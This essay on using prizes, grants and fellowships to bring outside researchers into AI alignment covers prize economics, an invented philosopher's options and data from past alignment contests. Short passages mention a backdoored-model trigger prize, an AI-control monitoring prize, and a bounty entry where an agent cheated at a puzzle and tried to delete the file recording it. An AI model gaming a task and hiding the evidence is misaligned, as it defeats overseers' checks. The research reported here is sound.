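# Prizes, grants and fellowships as ways to bring researchers from other fields into AI alignment

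## How a prize, a grant and a fellowship differ for a researcher from another field

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Much of it is experimental machine learning, in which a team trains a model, looks for places where it doesn't behave as they wanted, and tries to fix them. Some of it is closer to philosophy or mathematics, such as work on corrigibility, which is an AI system's disposition to help the people in charge of it find and correct its flaws. Researchers still disagree about what that disposition consists of, and much of the disagreement is conceptual.

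Since at least 2017, funders have tried to bring philosophers, mathematicians, physicists, economists and other outsiders into AI alignment. An outsider here is a researcher whose training and main work were outside alignment and machine learning when a programme reached them.

Funders give several reasons for supporting outside researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, wrote in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that substantial breakthroughs will require ideas and tools from different fields. Marcelo Mattar, a psychologist who advises UK AISI's grant programme, expects cognitive science to guide the design of aligned systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, presents outside research partly as a hedge. It said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that today's dominant methods may not scale, and that if they don't,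 the field will need foundational work whose success or failure doesn't depend on how those methods perform.

Max Harms, an alignment researcher who manages a small philanthropic fund for corrigibility, wrote in *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) that nearly all AI safety money goes to testing models, containing them or reading their internals. After reading more than 100 grant applications, he reported in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* that almost nobody had proposed philosophical work or a mathematical formalization, both of which he wanted.

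### Five instruments

An open prize is open to anyone, and the funder pays it after the work is done to whoever did it best or met a stated target. A retroactive prize also rewards finished work, but there is no entry process, and the funder chooses from work that researchers have already published. One funder can use both, as Open Philanthropy, a large foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, did in 2023. It ran an essay contest on its views about AI with first prizes of $50,000. It also gave $75,000 to a forecasting tournament outside the contest, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

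A fast grant gives a researcher money before the work begins, based on a short proposal that the funder decides on within weeks. A mentored fellowship is a fixed period of paid research under an experienced alignment researcher, usually in a cohort. A residency is a paid stay at a laboratory or research institute, with access to its staff and tools.

A programme's name is a poor guide to whether it is a prize, a grant or a fellowship. The *PIBBSS research residency 2026* is a short mentored fellowship by the definitions above, because it gives mathematicians six weeks with a mentor, at the end of which they should have a research proposal to take to funders. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and offers outside researchers a stipend, access to the company's models and technical support, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to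 Fund External AI Research* (2026). Most of this is what one would expect from a residency.

It helps to ask the same five questions of each instrument.

| | When does the money come? | What evidence does the funder pay on? | Who bears the risk of failure? | What comes besides money? | How much experts' time does it use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open prize | After the work | A finished entry, set against rivals or a target | The entrant | Prestige, sometimes an invitation to meet people in the field | Little if the target is easy to check, a lot if judges must weigh essays |
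| Retroactive prize | After publication, sometimes by years | Published work | The researcher, or whoever paid her salary at the time | Prestige | Searching and reading, with no applications to process |
| Fast grant | Before the work | A short proposal and a track record | The funder, for the money | Sometimes computing or an expert to consult | Reading proposals, then not much |
| Mentored fellowship | During the work | An application and interviews | The funder for the stipend, the fellow for her time | A mentor, a cohort, an office, often housing | Interviews, then months of mentoring |
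| Residency | During the work, often as a salary | A record and a research plan | Mostly the host | Staff, tools, computing | Selection, then continuing access to staff |

The column on experts' time is the easiest to underrate. In his 2026 essay *AI safety prizes*, Oscar Delaney recommends prizes where judges can easily verify a solution, as with a mathematical proof. He doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for that. The alternative is a panel of experts making qualitative judgements, and he isn't sure that judging papers is the best use of their time.

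Grants have the same problem at the application stage. Harms found about three quarters of his applications unpromising, but still had to read them. To award eight grants, he also checked 93 of the applications against a second opinion from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and held video calls with a handful of finalists. The checking took about 13 hours, much of it spent multitasking. Mentoring still takes more time per person, since a mentor who gives one fellow just an hour a week for three months also spends about 13 hours.

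### A philosopher with eighteen months left

Marta, an invented example, is a philosopher with eighteen months left on a postdoctoral contract. She writes about deference, or when someone should act on another person's judgement instead of her own. A friend tells her that corrigibility is more or less the same question applied to a machine. She is curious, but she will need a job when the contract ends, and a philosophy department will judge her mainly on her philosophy papers. Working on corrigibility would use months she could otherwise spend on those papers.

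An open prize is the easiest option for Marta to try, because nobody has to approve her first. The *Inter-AI Morality Prize*, from Cambridge Digital Minds, a group at the University of Cambridge, has a first prize of $20,000 and a deadline of 1 May 2027. Its subject, how AI systems treat one another, is closely related to alignment, and its organizers say they want new voices. Marta can write an entry in the evenings and keep her salary, though she gives up whatever else she would have written.

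Marta's odds are poor, though perhaps no worse than elsewhere. AI Alignment Awards, an earlier pair of contests on corrigibility and on AI systems that learn the wrong goal from their training, required no previous experience in AI safety. It drew 118 submissions and, according to its announcement of the winners, awarded seven of them between $5,000 and $16,000 and five more $1,000 each. Roughly one entry in ten won money, and the average payout per submission was between $340 and $1,000. If Marta spends two months on an entry and loses, she has a draft that she may be able to turn into a journal article, but no money, no mentor and quite possibly no idea why she lost. Delaney notes that would-be entrants may be too poor or too risk-averse to work without guaranteed pay. Marta's salary protects her for now, but it will protect her much less in month seventeen.

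A retroactive prize requires no extra work, but she also can't plan around one. Harms gave out $27,000 in July 2026 and another $48,000 in September to about two dozen researchers in all, an average of around $3,000 each. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (2026), he called the awards more ad hoc than he would like and said they reflect only his own view. He finds candidates by watching a few online forums and preprint servers and by asking for tips, so he could easily miss a paper in a philosophy journal. His largest September award to a single named paper's author, $14,000 to Rubi Hudson, was for a paper he admits he missed when it came out.

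"Largest" is only a guess based on the order in which Harms lists the awards. The amount matters less than the fact that a specialist who was looking for such work still overlooked it.

Philosophers can also win prizes for work published in their own discipline. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI announced in *Associate Professor Raphaël Millière awarded APA AI2050 Prize for Early Career Researchers* that Millière had won for a 2025 paper on alignment in *Philosophical Studies*. A paper like that counts in a philosophy department with or without a prize, so Marta would still have a useful publication if her own article won nothing.

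A fast grant would let the researcher work on alignment during the day instead of in the evenings. Grants vary widely in size. In 2023, OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individuals. Applicants needed no alignment experience and were to get an answer within four weeks of the closing date. Harms expects to give $5,000 to $35,000, and thinks something has gone wrong if the application takes more than a few hours to write. His *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* describes eight grants, including $20,000 to Xuanyi Wang, a recent philosophy graduate, and Shuo Li Liu, an economist at Princeton, for eight weeks of work on a formal theory of corrigibility. A physician got $1,500 for a pilot study.

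With $20,000, Marta could take a few months of unpaid leave if her university agrees to pause her contract. If it doesn't, the leave uses up part of her eighteen months. If the work fails, she keeps the money and the funder takes the loss. Harms openly accepts this. He thinks there is a good chance that many of his less established grantees won't deliver much, and he takes that as a sign that the fund is reaching the people it is meant for.

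She is more likely to have trouble earlier, with the proposal. Harms counts obviously AI-written applications against the applicant, and concedes that this hurts brilliant outsiders who lack the context to write a compelling one themselves, but he gave several applicants feedback and let them try again. Some funders offer more help after the award. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, for example, can also provide computing resources and an alignment researcher to consult. But a grant alone leaves Marta in a department where probably nobody else works on alignment.

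To have colleagues, she would need a mentored fellowship. PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), runs one for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers from fields including philosophy. The winter programme in Cape Town lasts about three months, from November 2026 to February 2027. Fellows get $3,000 a month, housing, weekday meals, a flight and a mentor, and they join a cohort of about 20. PrincInt says the summer 2026 programme was in London and paid $4,000 a month plus housing support.

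Marta would have had to apply by 20 July, go through several rounds of interviews and wait until as late as mid-September for an answer. She would then have had to move to another continent and commit full-time. Unless her contract was paused, this would take up a sixth of the time she has left. Even if her project failed, she would have received about $9,000 in stipend, given a talk at the closing symposium, and met some twenty people in the field and a mentor who could write her a reference.

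*AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) cites an estimate that the selective full-time programmes accept around 3–10% of applicants, which is no higher than the share of entries that won money from AI Alignment Awards. But to apply for a fellowship, Marta only has to write a personal statement and perhaps do some interviews, whereas to enter a contest she has to do the research first, and that work goes unpaid if she loses.

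For now, residencies suit Marta least. Anthropic's is for established technical leaders. Larkin lists the one at MATS, a large training programme for alignment researchers, as open to people from a wide range of backgrounds and paying $155,000 to $285,000 a year for six to 24 months. But residents pursue their own long-term research agenda, and Marta first heard of corrigibility last month. If she got a place for a year, she would in practice be leaving philosophy. If her agenda failed, she would have savings and good contacts, but also a year's gap in the publications that a philosophy department would look for.

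### What a funder might be hoping for

Suppose Marta wins a contest by distinguishing between deferring to a person and deferring to whoever holds an office. She takes the prize money and goes back to philosophy. Two years later, researchers she has never met are testing AI models on her distinction. The prize has produced a lasting idea, meaning one that people other than its author still use, test or develop two years after it appeared.

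Now suppose instead that she does the fellowship, and her project goes nowhere. Nobody cites it. But she likes the work, finds a job studying how models respond to correction, and is still there two years on. She is a lasting researcher: a recruit still doing alignment research two years after the prize, grant or fellowship ended. The fellowship has yielded no lasting idea at all. (In either story Marta might have got there without the programme, which is a separate problem for anyone counting successes.)

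Harms thinks that if $25,000 moves someone from building more capable AI into alignment, the career change matters vastly more than the project the money paid for. He adds that most people don't change careers easily, and that those who do are prone to leave again.

Much of the disagreement between supporters of prizes, grants and fellowships comes from different views of what an outsider is missing. People who favour prizes think outsiders mainly lack a reason to try. In their view, funders can't tell in advance who will have the good idea, so they should announce a problem, let anyone attempt it and pay for what turns out well. This approach depends on outsiders entering and on judges recognizing good work.

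Supporters of fast grants think a lack of time keeps researchers from other fields out of alignment. In their view, a capable economist or mathematician already knows how to do research and can apply her own methods to alignment once someone funds her time. This assumes that a short proposal is enough to identify such people, and that they can navigate an unfamiliar field mostly on their own.

The case for mentored fellowships and residencies is that newcomers mostly lack someone to tell them which problems are promising and which are dead ends, and colleagues who make staying in the field a realistic option. This help takes many hours of experts' time, so it can reach only a few newcomers at once. It is worthwhile only if the fellows do better than equally able people who never got a place.

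## The case for open prizes

Suppose a foundation wants a good account of when an AI system should defer to the people in charge of it. It could give a grant to one of the few philosophers its staff have heard of, or it could publish the question and promise $100,000 for a good answer. The argument for publishing the question is that the best answer may come from someone the staff would never have picked. They can probably recognize a good answer even if they couldn't write one, and the foundation pays only if it gets one. A well-known prize may also attract people who wouldn't do the work for the money alone.

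Economists call this pull funding. *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke, 2015) contrasts it with push funding, such as a grant. Delaney applies the argument for pull funding to AI safety. He most favours prizes for devices that verify what a data centre's chips are doing, because engineers can specify in detail what such a device must do. He doubts anyone can do the same for alignment.

### Who will have the idea?

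*Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search* (Jeppesen and Lakhani, 2009) begins with the longitude prize. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a reliable way of finding a ship's longitude at sea. Isaac Newton, the main scientific adviser to the judging board, held that only an astronomical method could work, so a board that gave out grants on his advice would have funded astronomers. But John Harrison, an unknown carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with an accurate clock.

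Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, credit the economist Brian Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983) with the first formal treatment of how the choice between a prize, a patent and a research contract should depend on what funders and researchers each know. If a funder knew the cost and value of every project, it could pick the best ones and pay on delivery. A prize becomes attractive when the funder knows what an answer is worth, but researchers know more about what it would cost them to find it. Suppose a funder offers $50,000 for a proof that one mathematician could finish in a month and another in two years. The first has good reason to enter and the second has good reason to stay away, so the funder doesn't need to find out which of them could finish sooner.

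A contract works better than a prize when the funder can learn through negotiation who is best placed to do the work, because the funder can then pay only that person. With a prize, several people may enter when one would have been enough, and the best-placed person may not enter at all. Gallini and Scotchmer conclude that a simple prize works well when only one researcher is qualified and the prize equals the answer's value to society. When there are several candidates, they recommend combining fixed payments with prizes tailored to each.

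This result is a problem for supporters of open contests, who want as many entrants as possible. But it assumes the funder already knows what the project is worth and only has to decide who should do it. In alignment, funders often can't tell whether an approach has any value until someone tries it.

Outsiders also may not have better information than funders. Marta, the philosopher in the previous section, knows how quickly she can write about deference. She doesn't know whether alignment researchers had her idea years ago and found a flaw in it, but a funder with a good adviser might. Even when the researcher knows a project's prospects better than the funder, paying for results may not be the best policy, according to *Push or Pull?* (Rietzke and Chen, 2016).

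Do people from distant fields actually win open contests? Jeppesen and Lakhani looked at InnoCentive, a website where companies post research problems, most of which their own laboratories have failed to solve. Anyone can enter, and the company's scientists judge the entries without knowing who wrote them. Of 166 problems, the companies declared 49 solved. Jeppesen and Lakhani then asked people who had submitted solutions to rate how far the problem was from their own expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). Among the 320 who gave complete answers, each step further away went with a 3.3% better chance of having won. (The statistics suggest that this means 3.3 percentage points. About 12% of the respondents had won, so that would be a large effect.)

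The evidence is thin, though. The survey reached only 39 winners, and the 3.3% figure is statistically significant only at the 10% level. When Jeppesen and Lakhani left out people who had worked in teams, the link between distance and winning weakened further.

The distant solvers also had expertise of their own. About 65% of the respondents had PhDs, and nearly three quarters of the winners built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. A typical success would be something like Jeppesen and Lakhani's example of a physicist who solved a chemical engineering problem by applying electromagnetism. This is encouraging for a mathematician with a theorem that nobody in alignment has heard of. But people were more likely to submit a solution when the problem matched their declared interests, so a funder can't assume that distant solvers will enter, even though they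 seem to have done well when they did.

A funder also has to decide how many people to let in. More entrants raise the chance of a brilliant answer, but each is less likely to win and so has less reason to try hard. Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, a platform where programmers have 75 minutes to solve a set of problems. TopCoder splits each contest into virtual rooms, nearly all with 15 to 20 people, and the exact number varies more or less by chance. The researchers could therefore compare 9,661 small contests over 645 problems.

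Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, on problems typically worth 250, 500 or 1,000 points. The best score in the room also fell, by about 5.5 points, when a problem came from a single area such as basic mathematics, but it rose by about 2 points when a problem combined several areas.

Open questions in alignment surely combine several areas, so this result favours opening prizes to everyone. But the gain is small, and all the contestants were already skilled programmers. Software also scored the answers, so the best one was very unlikely to be missed. A panel reading fifty essays can miss the best one, and each additional essay makes it harder to find.

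### Recognizing a good answer

Judging is easy when the organizers already know the answer. Jane Street, a trading firm, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered $50,000 for finding the hidden trigger in an AI model that they had backdoored, meaning they had made it behave differently when given a particular input. Delaney thinks some other problems in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, would suit prizes because entries would also be easy to judge. He would also consider a prize in AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are misaligned. Entrants would use a weak model to build a supervisor that catches a stronger model's malicious actions at a set rate and within a set computing budget.

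The ARC Prize is a larger contest with a checkable target. It pays for AI systems that solve visual puzzles people can do without training, and software marks the answers to a private set of these puzzles. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that 1,455 teams submitted 15,154 entries, and that the best one solved 24% of the private puzzles. However, the prize is for making AI more capable, and a high score is no evidence that a system does what people intend. The organizers also paid for work that takes judgement to assess. They gave $50,000 for the best of 90 papers, compared with $25,000 for the top score.

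Some contests have entries that can be partly checked, while the rest of the judging is a matter of taste. Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues (2025) ran a contest for examples of AI agents misbehaving, described in *Misalignment Bounty*. They received 295 submissions and gave nine awards of $250 to $1,000. In the top entry, an agent had to solve a puzzle by hand but wrote a program to do it instead. When the game detected this, the agent tried to delete the file that recorded the cheating.

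Entrants had to package each scenario with its software environment, so anyone can rerun it and see what the agent does. But an AI judge and then human reviewers chose the winners, partly on novelty and "viral potential", which no test can settle. Turtayev and colleagues add that people could keep adjusting a scenario until it met the criteria, which isn't the same as finding an agent that misbehaves unprompted.

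Entrants will aim at whatever criterion decides who gets the money, and this can go badly wrong even when a computer does the marking. A funder might offer a prize for the best score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Its designers favoured questions that one model, GPT-3, got wrong. An equally unreliable model with different weaknesses would therefore score better, and so would a model trained on the answers.

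Suppose that Marta enters a contest on corrigibility with her distinction between deferring to a person and deferring to whoever holds an office. A judge can check that the distinction is clear and look for counterexamples. It is much harder to tell whether the distinction would help anyone stay in charge of a system more capable than they are, and two good judges could easily disagree. Recognizing a good answer here may be easier than producing one, but it is still difficult.

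Delaney worries that entrants will then put their effort into guessing what the judges like. This would probably hurt outsiders most. An established alignment researcher, unlike Marta, has read the judges' work for years and knows which arguments they find tiresome. Anonymous judging, which InnoCentive uses, would hide Marta's name, but the judges would still see her unfamiliar vocabulary.

She also has to trust that the funder will pay. Gallini and Scotchmer point out that the funder of a vaccine prize could easily invent reasons to withhold the award, or make the opposite mistake and pay for a mediocre vaccine just before a better one comes along. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that examined a very large alignment prize in 2022, reported a related point from the alignment researcher Mark Xu. Outsiders need to know what a winning proposal would require, and they are unlikely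 to commit their time if the criterion is that five alignment researchers liked it.

Delaney imagines a prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, paid only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with a high degree of certainty that someone had done it. He doesn't favour it, because he expects progress to come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end wouldn't reward. He finds regular awards for the best alignment papers more plausible, though he has doubts about these too. A predictable yearly award would at least let newcomers read the winning papers from previous years and see what the judges value. Researchers who just missed out could improve their papers and try again.

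Another response is to wait before judging. In a comment under Delaney's essay, a reader proposes that ten juries, one a year, look back at the same year's contributions and each award $10 million to whatever most helped AI go well. Covering ten years of contributions this way would cost $1 billion. Later juries would have an easier task than judging a new essay, because they would have seen which ideas people went on to use. But a possible award in 2037 wouldn't help Marta pay her rent in the meantime.

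### Paying only for results

In the InnoCentive survey, losers had spent about 33 unpaid hours on a submission, and winners had spent about 112 hours. Companies received roughly ten submissions per problem, so the 166 problems must have taken around 60,000 hours. The prizes on offer averaged about $30,000, and the companies paid out on only 49 problems. They therefore paid about $25 to $35 per hour of work, depending on whether joint winners shared a prize, which is cheap for research by people who mostly had doctorates.

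A funder can reduce this burden by combining push and pull funding, as Delaney suggests. For instance, it could give promising entrants a few thousand dollars to get started and hold back most of the money for the winner. But someone must then choose the promising entrants in advance, which an open prize was supposed to avoid.

Delaney also sees a financial advantage in paying late. If a funder's investments double before it has to pay, a $1 million prize costs it only $500,000 in today's money. In another comment under his essay, a reader points out that if the entrant could also double her money in that time, the prize is worth only $500,000 to her today and motivates her accordingly. The funder comes out ahead only if it expects better returns than the entrants do.

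In 2022 some funders were considering much larger sums. The FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that soon collapsed with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, listed alignment prizes among its project ideas and suggested reverse-engineering an entire image-recognition network as one target. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, had expressed tentative interest in a prize of around $1 billion.

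Rethink Priorities estimated how much research such a prize would buy. It guessed that the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematics problems, had attracted about 7 million hours of work in 20 years. If an alignment prize attracted one fortieth as much, it would draw 175,000 hours of work. That would cost about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize, or $570 if a $100 million prize drew the same response. In a far more successful scenario, to which Rethink Priorities gave a 5% chance, the cost would be between $57 and $570 an hour.

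These numbers are very rough. The study took about 16 hours of work by one self-described junior generalist, who later doubted that the Millennium Prizes were a fair comparison. The cost per hour also matters less than it seems, because if somebody solved a problem worth $1 billion, the funder would have got what it paid for. The study's more serious finding was that nobody had such a problem to offer. Alignment researchers didn't agree on which questions mattered most, and few of those questions had an answer that anyone could clearly verify.

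Competition also gives people a reason not to share their findings. InnoCentive's solvers couldn't see who else was working on a problem, and about 80% of those surveyed hadn't consulted anyone outside their own team. Ten people can therefore reach the same dead end without telling each other. Delaney proposes smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that entrants share what they found.

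The ARC Prize suggests that a rule of this kind can work. It runs every year, and all the winning solutions and papers from 2025 are public. Chollet and colleagues note that the team with the top score that year had built on a winning entry from 2024. Entrants can still keep secrets during a contest, but only for months. Partial prizes help less with conceptual questions, because the judges would have to agree on what counts as part of an answer.

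### What prestige can do

Some people enter contests for reasons other than money. Only about a third of the TopCoder contests that Boudreau and colleagues describe offer cash, and the company's executives notice little difference in performance without it. Programmers care about their public rankings, partly because employers such as Google and Facebook are interested in those rankings. An alignment prize would help Marta less if the philosophers on a hiring committee had never heard of it.

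A larger prize may not solve this. Rethink Priorities found only a weak link between the size of a prize and its prestige, and would have been surprised if $1 billion drew many more submissions than $100 million. It suggested recruiting respected sponsors, such as prominent mathematicians. It also relayed a proposal to replace one $100 million contest with several $10 million contests, each aimed at a different group, such as philosophers or mathematicians. Philosophers might respond to smaller sums than machine-learning researchers do, since their field has less money.

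Marie Buhl, a colleague of the study's author, doubted that money would be much of a motive. Established computer scientists are already well paid and give up a lot by changing direction, so the people who most want the cash may not be the best researchers. She also argued that a contest is worth running only if a large share of its entrants come from outside alignment. Otherwise it mostly moves alignment researchers from one problem to another, and Delaney warns that the problem they leave may be more important.

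Publicity also carries a risk. Rethink Priorities says some AI researchers already suspect that alignment research is of poor quality, and a famous prize that is badly specified or looks frivolous could confirm that suspicion. An obscure prize would do less damage but attract fewer people.

### AI systems as entrants

In 2007 the physicist Garrett Lisi offered $100 to anyone who could find sign errors in his online physics notes. He announced the prize through the Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI), which funds physics research, but nobody took up the offer. In September 2026 an AI agent acting for a person called Arkadiy emailed him, reporting six errors. Lisi paid, as he recounts in FQxI's *I Paid the Clanker*, even though the errors had entered the notes years after the contest. When FQxI asked whether he wanted to run a second contest between humans and machines, he replied that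 people can no longer compete at checking mathematics.

The bounty worked as a way of finding errors, but it may not have got anyone interested in differential geometry, since Arkadiy didn't need to read any of the notes.

Alignment funders face the same problem with any target that software can check. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI systems could already reliably automate tasks where the training data cover the subject and success can be verified. A hidden trigger, a benchmark score or a formal proof provides that verification. The easiest prizes to judge are therefore the ones a person can increasingly win without learning much. This also undermines the estimate of how much human effort a billion-dollar prize would attract. Lisi notes that AI has already claimed one of the Millennium Prizes, and AI agents might do much of the work if a funder posted an equally precise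 alignment problem today.

A funder that wants the answer should be delighted when an AI system supplies it. If the funder wants more people working on alignment, it could turn to conceptual questions, where no program can confirm that an entry is right. But AI systems can write essays on corrigibility too, and a plausible essay now takes an entrant very little effort to produce, while the judges still have to read it. Delaney hopes that advanced AI will eventually take over some of the judging, and Turtayev and colleagues already used a model to screen their submissions. It is unclear how well AI screening or judging would work for philosophical arguments, where the judges' own standards are in dispute.

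A funder could also change what the winner gets. *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* (Che, Iossa and Rey, 2020) finds that a buyer who needs a new idea and then somebody to carry it out should reward the inventor mainly with an advantage in getting the follow-up contract, and use a cash prize only as a supplement. In an alignment contest, the winner might get a small cheque and a year's funding to develop the idea. This would appeal to Marta but be of little use to someone who had an agent write the entry and doesn't care about the subject. But the funder would then be running the contest mainly to decide who should get a grant.

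## Who entered and won the alignment contests

Between 2017 and 2023, funders ran four sizeable contests on AI alignment or AI risk that anyone could enter. Together they drew about 550 entries and paid out roughly $625,000. The organizers published the winners' names but seldom their occupations, and almost nothing about the people who lost, so it is much easier to say how many people entered than how many came from other fields.

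### What the organizers asked for

The AI Alignment Prize began in November 2017. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) offered $5,000 for novel ideas about aligning AI systems smarter than humans. Both were contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment ideas first appear. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano provided the money and had the final say on the winners. Entries could be technical, philosophical or strategic and had no minimum length, but they had to be first published online during the two-month contest. The organizers said the judging would be subjective.

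The organizers opened the prize to professionals as well as newcomers. When a reader who worked on alignment for a living asked whether he should leave it to others, they told him to enter. Another reader wondered what chance an amateur would have against professionals. The organizers asked how to spread the word, and readers suggested Facebook groups, the Effective Altruism Forum and the open threads of a popular blog. Marta, the philosopher from the first section, would probably have heard of the prize only if she already read these sites.

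In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which then consisted of Christiano and one colleague, Mark Xu, opened a contest on a much narrower problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and its owners watch the diamond through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. The system may in some sense know about the theft, since it can predict what the camera will show. The owners want to train it to tell them, but they can only reward answers that look right, so they may end up with a system that reports whatever a person watching the footage would believe.

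In *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC offered $5,000 for any training method that survived all the counterexamples it had published so far. It would pay up to $50,000 for a method that was new to ARC and either looked promising or needed a new idea to defeat. Entrants didn't have to solve the whole problem. ARC would pay everyone who met the standard, so they weren't really competing with one another, though ARC could raise the standard by publishing another counterexample. It encouraged basic questions and gave feedback on rough outlines.

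ARC also gave retroactive prizes totalling $11,000 to four people who had already suggested ideas. One of them, David Dalrymple, asked ARC to give a quarter of his $5,000 to Scott Viteri. In a comment under ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, Dalrymple explained that he would have been about half as likely to have his idea if he hadn't read an earlier comment by Viteri. Secrecy, which critics of prizes worry about, was not much of a problem here.

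Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that ARC was mostly looking for people to hire. He said ARC worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. He thought a general technical background was probably very important for doing well enough to be hired, but a background in alignment was not.

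AI Alignment Awards, which Open Philanthropy funded, went further in seeking outsiders. Its organizers told people who had never done alignment research that they were the main target audience. It ran two contests, one on corrigibility (building AI systems that let people shut them down) and one on goal misgeneralization (AI systems learning the wrong goal).

Questions that newcomers can answer are hard to write. An earlier call for suggestions, *Up to $500 for alignment contest ideas*, asked for a question that a smart high-school student could understand, that needed no knowledge of machine learning, and that had good answers short of solving alignment. AI Alignment Awards instead used two existing research problems and asked for a 500-word summary. The organizers expected to ask for more from entrants whose summaries were promising. In an early version of the rules, half the marks were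 for addressing the problem, a quarter for understanding it, and a quarter for explaining the proposal's limitations. The organizers advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but warned that most would be between $1,000 and $20,000.

Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest, which opened in March 2023, was more about AI risk than alignment. Entrants wrote essays that might change the foundation's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, and did not have to propose ways to make AI systems do what people intend.

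### What an entry was worth

| Contest | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Average per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ARC's ELK prize | 197 | 56 | $274,000 | $1,391 |
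| AI Alignment Awards | 118 | 12 | $66,000 | $559 |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,667 |

The LessWrong wiki gives the AI Alignment Prize's total as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000. ARC's 56 awards were 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. AI Alignment Awards counted five honourable mentions but listed six, including one for a person who didn't want to be named. The table uses five, and adding a sixth award of $1,000 would barely change the average.

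In the AI Alignment Prize, the average pay per entry rose more than fivefold while the number of entries fell by three quarters. If people had entered mainly for the money, the better-paid rounds would probably have attracted more entrants.

But entrants couldn't know the averages in advance. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) explained in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round* that the first round produced so much good work that they tripled the pool after the deadline. They promised at least $10,000 for each later round, and twice they paid more. The way entries were counted may also have changed. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) reported the number of participants for the third round, and limited each participant to one entry for the fourth. If some people were counted more than once in the early rounds, the number of participants fell less steeply than the reported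 counts suggest.

The averages also overstate what a newcomer could expect to win, because the same people kept winning. Without earlier winners and their entries, the average was $375 in the first round, about $257 in the second, $227 in the third and $625 in the fourth. (This assumes that earlier winners entered only in the rounds they won, and leaves out one fourth-round award that an earlier winner shared with a colleague.) Since the average fell over the first three rounds, some of those who dropped out may have judged their chances correctly. One entrant guessed that about 30 people had tried early on and then given up because the winning entries looked more polished than anything they could write.

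The fourth round drew only ten entries, which is harder to explain this way. It offered at least as much money as the third and stayed open for five and a half months, more than twice as long as any earlier round. Potential entrants could also see that only 12 people had taken part in the third round and that they had shared $10,000.

Entrants tended to play down the money. After the first round, one wrote that the prize had led him to put real effort into alignment and that he was confident the money wasn't the reason. He guessed that he had taken the prize as a sign that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs. John Maxwell, who won $2,000, said thoughtful comments could be almost more rewarding than cash. Slepnev concluded that nobody would do good AI safety work just for a chance at $5,000, and that prestige was the stronger incentive. These comments are weak evidence, since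 people may be reluctant to admit in public that they want the money, but they fit the numbers.

The contests don't show that larger sums would fail to attract researchers from other fields. ARC got 197 proposals in about six weeks, and its prize was reasonable pay for a student. A co-author of its ELK report, who had studied computer science, estimated that someone like her would need about 20 hours to read the report and write a proposal, and would have a 50% chance of winning $5,000. That is an expected $125 an hour before counting the larger prizes, several times what companies paid per hour of work on InnoCentive. But ARC was also offering a well-specified puzzle, quick feedback and a possible job, so it is impossible to say how many of the proposals were written for the money.

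Early entrants seem to have done better. ARC paid $70,000 for the 30 proposals that arrived before 14 January, or about $2,330 each. If its final totals include this batch, as they appear to, it paid about $1,220 each for the other 167. The keenest people may have entered first. ARC also said that its standards had shifted slightly between the two halves of the contest, and it warned entrants not to read much into failing to win. It said that most of the proposals explored approaches its staff had already considered.

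### What the winners did for a living

The AI Alignment Prize made 17 awards to 14 people. Three of them, Scott Garrabrant, Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Turner, won or shared eight of the awards, worth $38,000 of the $60,000 in prize money.

Most winners whose employers the organizers named already worked on AI risk. Garrabrant and Kosoy were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies alignment. Tobias Baumann and Caspar Oesterheld were at the Foundational Research Institute, which works on preventing large-scale suffering, including from AI. Stuart Armstrong was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

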